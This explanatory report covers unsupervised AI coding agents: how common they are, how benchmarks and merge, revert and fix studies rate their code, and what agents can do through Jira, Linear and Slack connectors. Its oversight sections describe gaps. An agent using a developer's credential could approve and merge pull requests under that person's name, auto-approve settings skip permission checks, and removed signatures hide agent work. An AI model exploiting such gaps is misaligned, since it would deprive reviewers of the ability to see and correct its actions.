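# Unsupervised AI coding agents: what they can do, how they are overseen and what goes wrong

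## What is an unsupervised coding agent, and how common are they?

A coding agent is an AI model that repeatedly reads files, runs commands and calls other software until it judges a task done. It is unsupervised when no person approves its individual steps, although a person may still review the result. Few programmers used coding agents before the spring of 2025. By September 2026, according to GitHub's own count, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of all code changes proposed on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. Whether and when a person checks that work depends on the steps a change goes through before it reaches the program's users.

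### The route of a code change

Programmers keep a program's source code in a repository, which stores the current files and all their earlier versions. To change the code, a programmer works on a separate copy, called a branch, so that unfinished edits don't affect anyone else's work. The programmer saves the edits in commits, each a set of changed lines with a short note on its purpose, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add these commits to the main version of the code.

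A pull request normally goes through two checks. Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds the program with the change and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. In code review, a second programmer reads the changed lines, asks questions, and approves them or sends them back. Somebody then merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the main version. The change reaches users at deployment, when the new version is put onto the servers or phones where it runs. Many teams deploy automatically after a merge, which makes the merge the last point at which a reviewer could stop a bad change from reaching users.

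The owner of a repository decides whether to require a passing CI run and an approving review before any merge. People who work alone usually merge their own pull requests without anyone else reading them.

### The agent loop

Older AI tools for programmers suggested the next line or block of code while a person typed. An agent takes over the whole task. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's loop into four steps. First, the agent's software sends the task description to a language model. Second, it searches the model's answer for requests to use a tool and for a statement that the task is complete. Third, it runs any requested tool, though it may ask the user for permission first if the tool is sensitive. Fourth, if the task is not complete, it adds the answer and the tool's output to the record of the run and sends the whole record back to the model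 for the next round.

The model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, gives it a list of available tools, carries out the requests it writes, such as "open this file", and returns the output. An agent building a new feature might search the repository for the relevant code, edit it, try to build the program, read the error messages, and keep editing until the tests pass. The agent may have written those tests itself. A long task can use hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, so developers tend to do other work until the agent stops.

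The run ends when the model outputs a message that the task is complete, and nothing outside the loop has to confirm this. Users can also turn off the permission question with a harness setting that accepts every tool request automatically. According to Robbes and colleagues, people who choose this setting are either particularly trusting, or particularly careful and have first prepared an extensive set of tests and a sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach.

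The best-known agents in late 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent, Google's Jules and Cognition's Devin. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), which tracks public activity on GitHub, counted about 1.6 million pull requests from Claude Code in the week to 25 October, 334,000 from Codex, 128,000 from Cursor and fewer than 30,000 from each of the other three. These counts don't measure market share, because Amplifying's *Methodology* lists 12 of 34 agents, including Windsurf and Gemini CLI, that leave no public mark the tracker can find. Tools that sign all their work by default also look bigger than tools that rarely sign it. Copilot came first, with 13,890 projects, in the sample that Robbes and colleagues studied in February 2026, which counted every project that had ever used a given tool. The products are also moving towards running many jobs at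 once. Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a Copilot app that runs agents in parallel across several repositories, and cloud sessions that a developer can move from an editor to the command line or the web.

### From a ticket to a draft pull request

A company can add software around the loop so that nobody has to steer it by hand. Inkitt, an online fiction publisher, did this for small, low-risk changes, and InfoQ's *Inkitt Builds a One-Shot PR Creator with Resumable Agent Orchestration* (2026) outlined the system in November. One such change might be a clearer error message on the sign-in page, entered as a ticket in the team's list of tasks.

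When the ticket enters the pipeline, an orchestrator, a program that directs the other parts, opens a job for it. The orchestrator reacts to events, such as the end of a step, and saves the job's state as it goes, so that a crash does not force the work to start over. It starts a coding agent in a container, a temporary, closed-off environment whose files are deleted with it. If an attempt fails, perhaps because the new code breaks a test, the orchestrator can try again up to a set limit, which prevents a task the agent can't complete from running up costs. Permission restrictions apply throughout. The pipeline produces a draft pull request, a proposed change marked "not ready to merge", which a person has to review and approve before it can enter the main version of the code.

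Inkitt's pipeline goes from ticket to draft without human involvement. People review the work at only one point, and that review is presumably short because Inkitt sends only small, low-risk tasks through the pipeline.

### Degrees of supervision

Inkitt's engineers review the finished pull request. A more cautious team can have the harness prompt a user to allow or refuse each file edit or command before the agent carries it out. A less cautious team lets changes take effect before anyone has looked at them, for instance by allowing an agent's pull request to merge and deploy as soon as CI passes. "Unsupervised" covers both this last case and Inkitt's, but at Inkitt a person can catch a fault in the code before it takes effect, while the less cautious team relies on automatic tests alone.

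The same product can work in all these ways, since supervision depends on settings and habits. Supervision can also vary within one run. While an agent's code waits for review, the agent may already have sent a message or changed a record in a live database. A reviewer who opens the pull request sees the proposed code but not those other actions.

An outsider also can't tell from the finished code how closely anyone watched the agent. Robbes and colleagues point out that when a commit carries an agent's name, the developer may have done anything from almost nothing to close reading and heavy editing. No count of agent activity can therefore show how much of it was unsupervised.

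### How common agent pull requests are

The largest count comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's yearly report on its platform, published on 28 October. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 110 million pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, roughly six times the number in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% over the same period. GitHub says the growth picked up around June. It mentions better models, a wider range of agent tools and more agents running in the cloud, but does not attribute the increase to any one of them.

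These figures imply that pull requests with no detected agent also grew, from about 90 million in March to perhaps 160 million in September. If the 110 million agent pull requests in September were a little over 40% of the total, GitHub received up to 275 million that month. March's total works out at about 108 million, including some 18 million from agents. People may have proposed more changes, but part of the growth could be from agents that GitHub failed to detect.

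*GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub counts a pull request only if its first draft came from a detectable agent, and that the company describes the total as a floor. An agent can escape detection in several ways. Some tools never sign their commits, and others let the user switch the signature off. Robbes and colleagues found developers who had written long instructions telling Claude Code not to sign, and one automated job that existed to strip the labels Codex adds. Other developers check the agent's code and commit it by hand under their own names. A "squash merge", which combines all of a pull request's commits into one, can also erase an agent's signature.

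The 40% figure is weaker evidence about oversight than it may seem. GitHub's category covers pull requests that an agent started, even though a developer may have rewritten half the code since, so it is broader than pull requests whose code an agent mainly wrote and submitted. It also includes pull requests that people read carefully. Rojas points out that agent-started changes must go through the same review and merge process as any other, but in many repositories that process includes no second reader. Only a separate count of reviews can show how often a second person reads the code. Reviewers probably have more to look through when an agent started the pull request, since about 87% of these change more than one file, compared with 79% of those with no detected agent.

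Robbes and colleagues measured how many software projects use coding agents. They studied 128,018 public repositories, each with at least 10 stars (bookmarks from other users), 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some activity in the previous three months, and excluded copies of other projects. They searched these for traces of 63 agents, including instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, commits that list an agent as an author, and telltale branch names and labels. They then checked about 400 flagged commits and about 400 flagged pull requests by hand, and found that 2% of the commits and 0.25% of the pull requests were clear false positives.

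On 21 February 2026 they found agent files, or settings that keep such files out of the repository, in 15,467 projects. Another 12,951 had no such files but did have commits with an agent's mark. Together these projects make up 22.20% of the sample, which is the conservative estimate. The high estimate tries to correct for hidden use. Only 61.03% of the projects with agent files also had a marked commit. If the same share holds for projects that use agents but have no agent files, there are about 21,220 of them (12,951 ÷ 0.6103), and the total rises to 28.66%. That assumption can't be tested with these data, and the researchers call the result "a very rough approximation".

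The growth in agent use is clearer than its exact level. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), by the same group, estimated that 15 to 19% of projects used agents in mid-October 2025. By the end of May 2026, the range was 31.63 to 38.23%. Use is much higher among new projects. The same method found agents in 71.83 to 76.15% of 12,794 projects that began between late August 2025 and early April 2026, and *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) describes a large proportion of new projects as almost entirely the work of agents.

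Other researchers have counted marks in public code. Amplifying repeatedly samples the 1,000 newest public pull requests. *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, examined commits to 15 widely used projects. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) looked for marks in the repositories behind the open-source packages that most other software depends on.

| Source | What it counts | Where | When | Share |
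|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, in EconoTimes | Pull requests with an agent's first draft | GitHub, generally including private repositories | September 2026 | Over 40% |
| Amplifying | Pull requests with a public agent mark | Newest public pull requests | To 27 September 2026 | 32.5% |
| Robbes and colleagues | Projects with any trace of an agent | Established public projects | End of May 2026 | 32–38% |
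| *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* | Commits with an agent mark | 5,682 repositories behind key packages | July 2026 | 5.3% |
| RedMonk | Commits with an agent mark | 15 widely used projects | First half of 2026 | Under 1% |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from whether they count projects or commits. One commit marked as an agent's is enough for a project to count as an adopter. In the February data of Robbes and colleagues, the median share of such commits was 6.7% among adopters with visible agent commits. So a third of projects can use agents while only a small fraction of all commits are marked as agent-written.

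The choice of projects matters as much. The scanner used in *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* found marks on 1.05% of commits in RedMonk's 15 projects in the first half of 2026, and on 4.13% of commits in the 5,682 repositories over the same months. Changing the sample therefore moved the result by three percentage points, compared with about half a point from searching for two extra kinds of mark. RedMonk had favoured projects in C, an old programming language, whereas the larger set includes many newer repositories that companies run.

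Private code is the biggest gap in these counts. Amplifying's weekly totals for the six main agents add up to about 2.1 million pull requests, or 9 million a month, a twelfth of the 110 million GitHub reports. The months differ and the estimates are rough, but outside researchers evidently cannot count most of GitHub's total. Robbes and colleagues suspect that companies use agents more than volunteers do, because employers pay for them.

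Agent use can also be overcounted, because a project may have tried an agent once, given up and left the instruction file behind. The same researchers looked at 500 projects whose share of agent commits had dropped to zero and found that half had added or edited agent files after the drop, which suggests that those teams were still using agents. They conclude that undercounting is more likely than overcounting, and the evidence supports them.

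The marks also differ in kind. In the key packages, the share of commits with an agent as the named author was 0.40% in August 2025 and 0.41% in July 2026, while the share declaring an agent's assistance rose from 0.08% to 4.92%. Claude Code, the source of most of the early-2026 jump, normally commits under its user's name and lists itself as co-author. It can do this after a run that nobody watched, so the rise does not necessarily mean that closely supervised work grew.

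## How well do agents finish software work on their own?

The best agents of late 2026 can complete some programming tasks that would take a skilled person a week or more, as long as the task is clearly specified and a program can check the result. They need help much more often with the messier work people give them inside companies. Two large comparisons of agents' merged code with human code seem to contradict each other. In one, teams undo changes by Claude and Codex less often than changes by people, but undo changes by two other agents more often. In the other, agents' changes as a whole need later fixes more often than people's.

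### What coding benchmarks measure

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks that are marked automatically. The best-known one, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problems that programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source projects. The agent receives the problem report and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its own change, called a patch, passes tests based on the original fix.

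OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models have probably seen the problems and their solutions in training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Contamination makes scores too high. OpenAI also found that tests taken from real pull requests are sometimes too strict, which can make scores too low. Programmers wrote these tests to confirm one particular change, so a different solution that works just as well may fail them.

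Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into an index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports software engineering scores of 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 164 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although GPT-6 Astra leads the overall index. Both models have since had successors. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis found a similar split in November with GDPx, its own benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering. A model's general ranking is evidently a poor guide to how well it programs, and neither Epoch's index nor GDPx measures how many of a team's own tickets an agent would complete.

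Some newer benchmarks use much larger tasks. In MirrorCode, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the web. It can only run the original from the command line and see its output. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 4.7 had rebuilt one program in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, believe the same job would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. Leading models from a year earlier could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. But the task suits an agent unusually well, because the original program supplies the right answer for any input it tries, while a programmer adding a new feature has no such reference.

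### How long a task an agent can complete

METR's own measure expresses an agent's ability as a length of time. METR pays experienced programmers to do a task and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. Each agent then attempts every task six times. METR's researchers fit a curve to the results in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's "50% time horizon". If a task takes a person time *t* and the agent's horizon is *h*, the curve has the form

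chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human times come from programmers who had never seen the code before, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer, and probably less for someone who knows the project.

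Even among tasks near an agent's 50% horizon, the chance of success can differ widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Results on the rest varied between attempts. Running the agent again after a failed attempt, as Inkitt's pipeline does, would therefore help with some failures and waste money on others.

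The length of the tasks that agents can finish has grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about half of the tasks that take a person five hours. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, this time horizon was around 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Citing a report by The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about one work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

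The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizon of any one model. By March the models had solved most of METR's tasks, so few remained that could distinguish between strong models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

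Equal steps on METR's scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's November update added far longer tasks, and more open-ended ones in which success depends on judgement. One of these was to design a new test for AI systems. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model on coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but they have no such check for whether a test is worth running or a feature is worth building.

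### How agents do on companies' own work

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI has also published figures on the tasks its researchers give to agents, many of which are programming tasks. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had required at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

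*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports newer figures that OpenAI gave in November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs checking on a model's training run, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

Based on METR's horizons, one would expect much better results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with the horizons OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. It uses a stricter standard, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's estimate for the strongest models on 1 September was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times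 OpenAI's figure, which therefore works out at about 12 minutes.

The exact ratio is unreliable. Naam derived the METR-style estimates from Epoch AI's index rather than from horizons METR had measured, and some of the tasks people set at work may be impossible. But the gap is too wide for these problems alone to explain. METR's older tasks were self-contained and had clear success criteria, while an employee's request often relies on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge.

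Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested models on its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and research planning as well as technical tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra an average score of 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong found that these two successor models and four others also fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

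Programmers who work with agents can still get a great deal done. Epoch AI looked at 7,524 merged pull requests in the public repository of OpenAI's Codex, from April 2025 to June 2026, and had three AI models estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed for each without AI. By these estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days. The figures cover people and agents working together, so they don't show what the agents would have achieved alone.

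### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A patch can pass every test and still be rejected because it repeats code that exists elsewhere in the project or breaks something the tests don't cover. The project's maintainers, the programmers responsible for its code, decide whether to accept it. In March 2026 METR (2026) published a study in which four maintainers of three projects from SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI. The pull requests covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code.

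The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other's decisions, or with their own earlier ones, about a third of the time. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

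After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem, despite passing the tests.

The conditions differed from those of normal work. Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. But METR told the maintainers not to mind missing tests, which favored the agents. The maintainers also had no CI results.

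The results may be out of date, since Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old. METR found that Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, the least serious of the reasons for rejection, and suspects that better instructions would remove many of the remaining problems. The study is still good evidence that test scores overstate the share of patches a project could use as they are, but it doesn't measure how large the gap is for agents of late 2026.

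### Why merge rates are a poor measure

Another measure, which may seem simpler, is how many agent pull requests real projects merge. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, tested this measure on AIDev, a public collection of agent pull requests from 2025. They took 9,799 closed pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars and found that maintainers had merged 6,179 (63%). They then read 717 of them closely to find out why each was merged or rejected.

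Of the 353 rejected pull requests in this sample, only 35.7% were clear failures by the agent, such as code that failed its tests or that a reviewer said didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons related to the project's workflow: somebody else had already fixed the problem, the pull request was only a trial, or everyone had stopped working on it. Maintainers closed the remaining 33.1% without giving a reason that the researchers could find.

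This can change how two products compare. Projects merged 71% of the pull requests from Codex and 54% of those from Devin, but this 17-point difference may have little to do with the quality of the code. Clear failures made up 48% of Codex's rejections and only 24% of Devin's. If the sample is representative, about 14% of all Codex's pull requests were clear failures, against 11% of Devin's. If every unexplained rejection is also counted as a failure, the figures are 24% for Codex and 25% for Devin.

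A merge is also weak evidence that the agent succeeded alone. Among the 364 merged pull requests in the sample, 15.4% needed visible help. In half of these cases the agent revised its work after a reviewer's comments, and in the other half a reviewer added commits. Nearly all of these cases involved Copilot or Devin. Another 79.1% were merged with no visible feedback or correction, which could mean that the code was good or that nobody looked at it closely.

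### Reverts and bugs in Greptile's data

What happens to code after the merge is a better test of its quality. The clearest sign of failure is a revert, a later change that undoes the merged one. In May, *Rise of the Overnight Agents*, by Gupta (2026), a co-founder of the automated code review company Greptile, compared four agents with people using data on several million pull requests from Greptile's customers.

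Gupta identified agents' work by marks such as co-author lines and branch names, and counted everything without one as human. In April 2026, 27.6% of merged pull requests had a mark, up from 0.86% in February 2025. Gupta counted reverts by the branch name GitHub creates when someone presses its revert button, so the count excludes reverts made by hand.

Gupta's second measure was how often someone other than the author edited the same files again within seven days. The third was the number of problems Greptile's own reviewer had flagged. The reviewer sorts problems into critical faults that would break the running program, less urgent bugs, and style issues.

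| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverts per 1,000 | Re-edited by someone else within 7 days | Critical faults per 10,000 lines | Real bugs per 10,000 lines | Style problems per 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 25,948 | 1.19 | 5.7% | 0.041 | 1.31 | 2.81 |
| Claude | 198,969 | 1.80 | 8.1% | 0.078 | 2.34 | 3.75 |
| Human | 674,880 | 2.72 | 10.0% | 0.099 | 1.94 | 2.88 |
| Cursor's background agent | 7,335 | 3.41 | 8.8% | 0.145 | 2.83 | 4.80 |
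| Devin | 11,131 | 3.50 | 13.5% | 0.038 | 1.47 | 2.64 |

The counts of merged pull requests and reverts cover 15 March to 14 April 2026, and the other columns cover April. Teams reverted a smaller share of Codex's and Claude's changes than of people's. They reverted a larger share of Cursor's and Devin's, but only about 25 and 39 changes respectively, so chance could explain the difference from the human rate.

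Gupta concluded that agents' code was "roughly fine", and wrote that several agents had fewer flags than humans at all three levels of severity. That is true of Codex and Devin. Claude had fewer critical faults than humans, but 21% more real bugs per line and 30% more style problems, and Cursor's agent was worse than humans at every level. Since Claude produced more than 80% of the agent pull requests in the data, a typical line of agent code probably had more real bugs than a typical line of human code. Agents as a whole did better than humans only on critical faults, which are the rarest. In human code, Greptile's reviewer flagged about one critical fault per 100,000 lines, compared with about one real bug per 5,000.

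The kinds of bugs differed too. Gupta searched the reviewer's comments for 13 common problems and found that Claude had a higher rate than humans for 12 of them. Its rate of missing checks that keep customers' data separate was 1.75 times the human rate. Cursor's agent was 3.45 times as likely as people to write code that queries a database repeatedly when one query would do. Devin was at or below the human rate in nearly every category, despite its high revert rate. Gupta guesses that Devin sometimes completes the wrong task, which a search for known types of bug would not detect.

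Greptile's automated reviewer had checked all of these pull requests, and developers presumably fixed some of the problems it found before merging. Revert rates may therefore be higher for teams that merge agents' code without such a check.

### Later fixes in open-source projects

Teams more often repair a faulty change than undo it completely, which they rarely do. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for these repairs in the AIDev collection, which Peralta and colleagues also used. Their sample contained 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones, all from projects with at least 500 stars.

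For each merged pull request, the researchers searched for a later one that was labelled as a fix, changed at least one of the same files and was merged within 30 days. Many of these were unrelated to the first change. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 pairs by hand to see whether the later pull request really fixed the earlier one, and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified the rest. A researcher who checked the model's work found that 90% of the pairs it had classified as real fixes were correct, for both agents' and humans' pull requests.

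The main comparison covers 2,012 agent and 4,063 human pull requests, the part of the sample for which both groups had a full 30 days of follow-up within the same period. Of the agents' merged changes, 3.68% later needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of the humans', a difference of about 13 per 1,000. In the 218 repositories that contained both kinds, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. The 95% confidence interval is 1.10 to 2.39, so the odds for agents could be only slightly higher or more than double.

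The agent that wrote the original change opened 69.6% of the fixes, and people opened 27.4%. A fix opened by Codex is counted the same way whether Codex discovered the mistake itself or a developer found it and told Codex to repair it, so the figure can't show that agents fix their own mistakes without supervision.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also looked for warning signs that a reviewer could have seen before the merge, but found few. Time under review and the number of comments were nearly the same whether or not a change later needed fixing. But within one repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of a later fix, perhaps because agents need many attempts when they have not fully understood a task.

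### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference is that Greptile's figure for human changes counts reverts (2.72 per 1,000), while the open-source figure counts changes that needed a fix (about 23 per 1,000). Fixes are much more common than reverts, so an agent could cause fewer serious failures than a person and still leave more ordinary bugs, as Claude did in Greptile's data. It had fewer reverts and critical faults than humans but more real bugs.

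Greptile's measure of re-edited files would also miss many of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, because it excludes changes by the same author. Claude Code normally works under its user's name, so when a developer has it repair its own earlier work, the repair isn't counted. Devin often has its own account, so a developer's edits to its code are counted, which may partly explain Devin's high figure.

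The agents in the open-source comparison submitted their work between December 2024 and June 2025, almost a year before the period Greptile's figures cover, the spring of 2026. Models improved a lot in between, and the mix of products changed. Claude Code supplied only 63 of the 4,505 agent pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could follow for a full month, but it dominates Greptile's data. Codex had the lowest revert rate in Greptile's data but the highest rate of later fixes in the older data, at 5.5%, compared with 3.7% for Devin. Codex may have improved more than Devin, but nobody can be sure because the projects and measures also differ.

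The projects differ too. Popular open-source projects have many outside users who report bugs, and a bug that nobody reports may never get fixed. Greptile's customers are organisations that chose to use an automated reviewer. Their code may have fewer users, and their developers may know better what to ask an agent for.

People may also give agents the safer tasks, which would make agents look better than they are. To test this, Gupta compared pull requests from the same developers and found that the agents' were slightly larger, with a median of 171 changed lines against 143. But size is a weak measure of risk, because renaming a function throughout a project can change hundreds of lines and is usually harmless, while one wrong line in the login code can lock out every user. Gupta acknowledges that developers may keep the risky changes for themselves.

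Greptile's headline result is also weaker when agents' changes are compared with the same developers' own work. For changes to a single file, agents had 3.36 reverts per 1,000 and the developers had 2.99. The rates were about equal for changes to two or three files, and agents did better only on larger changes. The agents' rates in this comparison are all well above the 1.80 per 1,000 for Claude in the main table, and Gupta doesn't explain why.

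Finally, the "human" groups contain AI-written code. By 2026 most programmers had AI in their editors, and Gupta suspects that the supposedly human pull requests are nearly as AI-generated as the rest. Pull requests from agents that leave no identifying mark are also counted as human. This makes the two groups look more alike than they are, but by itself it could explain why agents had fewer reverts than people only if the unmarked AI code was worse than the marked code.

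The best supported of these explanations is that the studies count different things, because Greptile's own bug figures show the same pattern. Earlier work by Rahman and Shihab, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, is also consistent with it. Rahman and Shihab found that developers change agents' code less often than human code after it is merged, but that a larger share of those changes correct mistakes.

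## What can an agent do in ticketing, messaging, cloud and payment systems?

By the end of 2026, a coding agent with the right access can close a ticket, email a customer, open a cloud account and pay for it. Some of these actions are easy to reverse and others are permanent. Most leave little trace in the pull request a reviewer reads. Vendors explain in detail what agents can do in these systems, but there is very little public evidence of how often agents do it.

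### How an agent reaches other software

Most business software has an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that other programs can send it, such as "create a ticket with this title". An agent can write a script that sends these requests, or run a command-line program from the vendor. It can also use a connector, which gives the model a list of tools and a description of each. Atlassian, Slack and Google offer connectors that follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so one connector can work with many agents.

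According to Atlassian, which makes the ticketing system Jira, the agent's program first contacts the connector. The connector requires the user to sign in and grant access, or accepts a token instead. The agent can then use the tools, but only within the account's existing permissions.

Either way, the agent gets a credential, which is a key or token that gives its holder defined rights in another system. A user who signs in approves a list of "scopes", which are narrow rights such as sending messages. An API token works more like a password, so an agent can use one when nobody is at the screen. Atlassian's *Authentication and authorization* recommends tokens only for automated jobs. An administrator's list of approved AI programs doesn't apply to agents that use tokens, so Atlassian leaves token access off until an administrator turns it on.

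The credential also determines whose name the agent works under. Slack offers developers a sample app that posts messages "as and on behalf of the user". Linear, a ticketing system, gives outside agents their own accounts. According to Linear's *Agent platform*, an administrator chooses which teams such an agent can work with, and the agent can't manage users or access administrators' settings. Atlassian lets an agent use either a person's own token or a key for a service account, which belongs to no particular person.

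A separate account makes an agent's work easier to trace and its rights easier to restrict. If the agent uses its user's account, it may be able to do nearly everything the user can, and colleagues may not know which of the two did something. But separate accounts aren't always available. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Linear assign somebody else's agent*, a user who wanted one agent for the whole team learned that Cursor offers service accounts only on its Enterprise plan.

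### Ticketing: Jira and Linear

Atlassian's *Supported tools*, last updated in November 2026, lists what an agent can do through the company's connector. In Jira, it can create and edit tickets, change their status, write comments, and start or close a sprint (a team's fixed period of work). It can also approve and merge pull requests in Bitbucket, where teams store code, and approve or decline pending requests in the company's help-desk product.

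An agent with a developer's credential could approve a pull request under that developer's name, so a recorded approval does not prove that a person read the code.

Most changes to a ticket can be undone, because Jira keeps a history of them and anyone with access can restore the old value. Deleting a ticket, comment or attachment is permanent. Atlassian leaves the deletion tools off until an administrator enables them, and administrators can also turn other groups of tools on or off.

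Restoring a ticket does not undo any actions it triggered. Atlassian's *Connect any coding agent to your system of record* describes rules that start Copilot, Cursor or Claude when somebody creates a ticket, adds a label or changes a status. In one example, an agent looks through open security tickets every morning, opens pull requests with fixes for the simple ones and refers the complex ones to a person. The agent decides which are simple, so a person sees a difficult case before work starts only if the agent recognises it as difficult.

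These rules are available to paying customers who have Atlassian's AI features enabled. Atlassian has also announced "agent loops", which would search the backlog for suitable unassigned tickets and turn them into pull requests without a separate rule for each event. They were only in private early access when Atlassian announced them.

Linear has done something similar. Since June, its own agent has been able to write code with Claude Code or Codex, and it can attempt to fix a new bug before an engineer looks at it. Linear (2026) says it resolves about 30% of its own incoming bug reports this way, mostly on the first attempt. This is one of the few usage figures these companies have published, but Linear sells the product and doesn't say how closely its engineers checked the fixes. The agent submits its code as a draft pull request, and Linear relies on the customer's existing GitHub rules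 to control what ships.

In July, Linear added always-on jobs, now called automations, which can start on a schedule, when a ticket arrives, or when somebody posts in a Slack channel. According to Linear's *Automations*, the owner can limit an automation to certain teams, let it read code but not change it, and prevent it from editing anything except the ticket that started it. Every automation has a history of its runs.

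An automation can also use connectors to other services, which act through the account of the person who added them. By default the agent needs approval to use a connector's tools, but the owner can tick "Automatically approve all tool calls". An engineer who ticks this lets the automation act under their name in another service whenever a suitable ticket comes in, perhaps months later and at a colleague's request.

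### Messaging: Slack and email

With Slack's connector, which Claude Code and Cursor both support, an agent can search private channels and direct messages, send or schedule messages to any type of conversation, create channels and upload files. The connector has no tool for editing or deleting messages, so an agent that posts something wrong can only post a correction. A person can delete the message, but colleagues may already have read it.

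Slack administrators decide which apps can connect and can check each app's actions in an audit log. Slack also limits how many requests an app can make, but an agent can still schedule 50 or more messages a minute, enough to spread a mistake. When Linear's automations use the workspace's shared Slack connection, they can't search messages across the workspace, and each message they post links to the run that produced it. They can still alert a whole channel at once.

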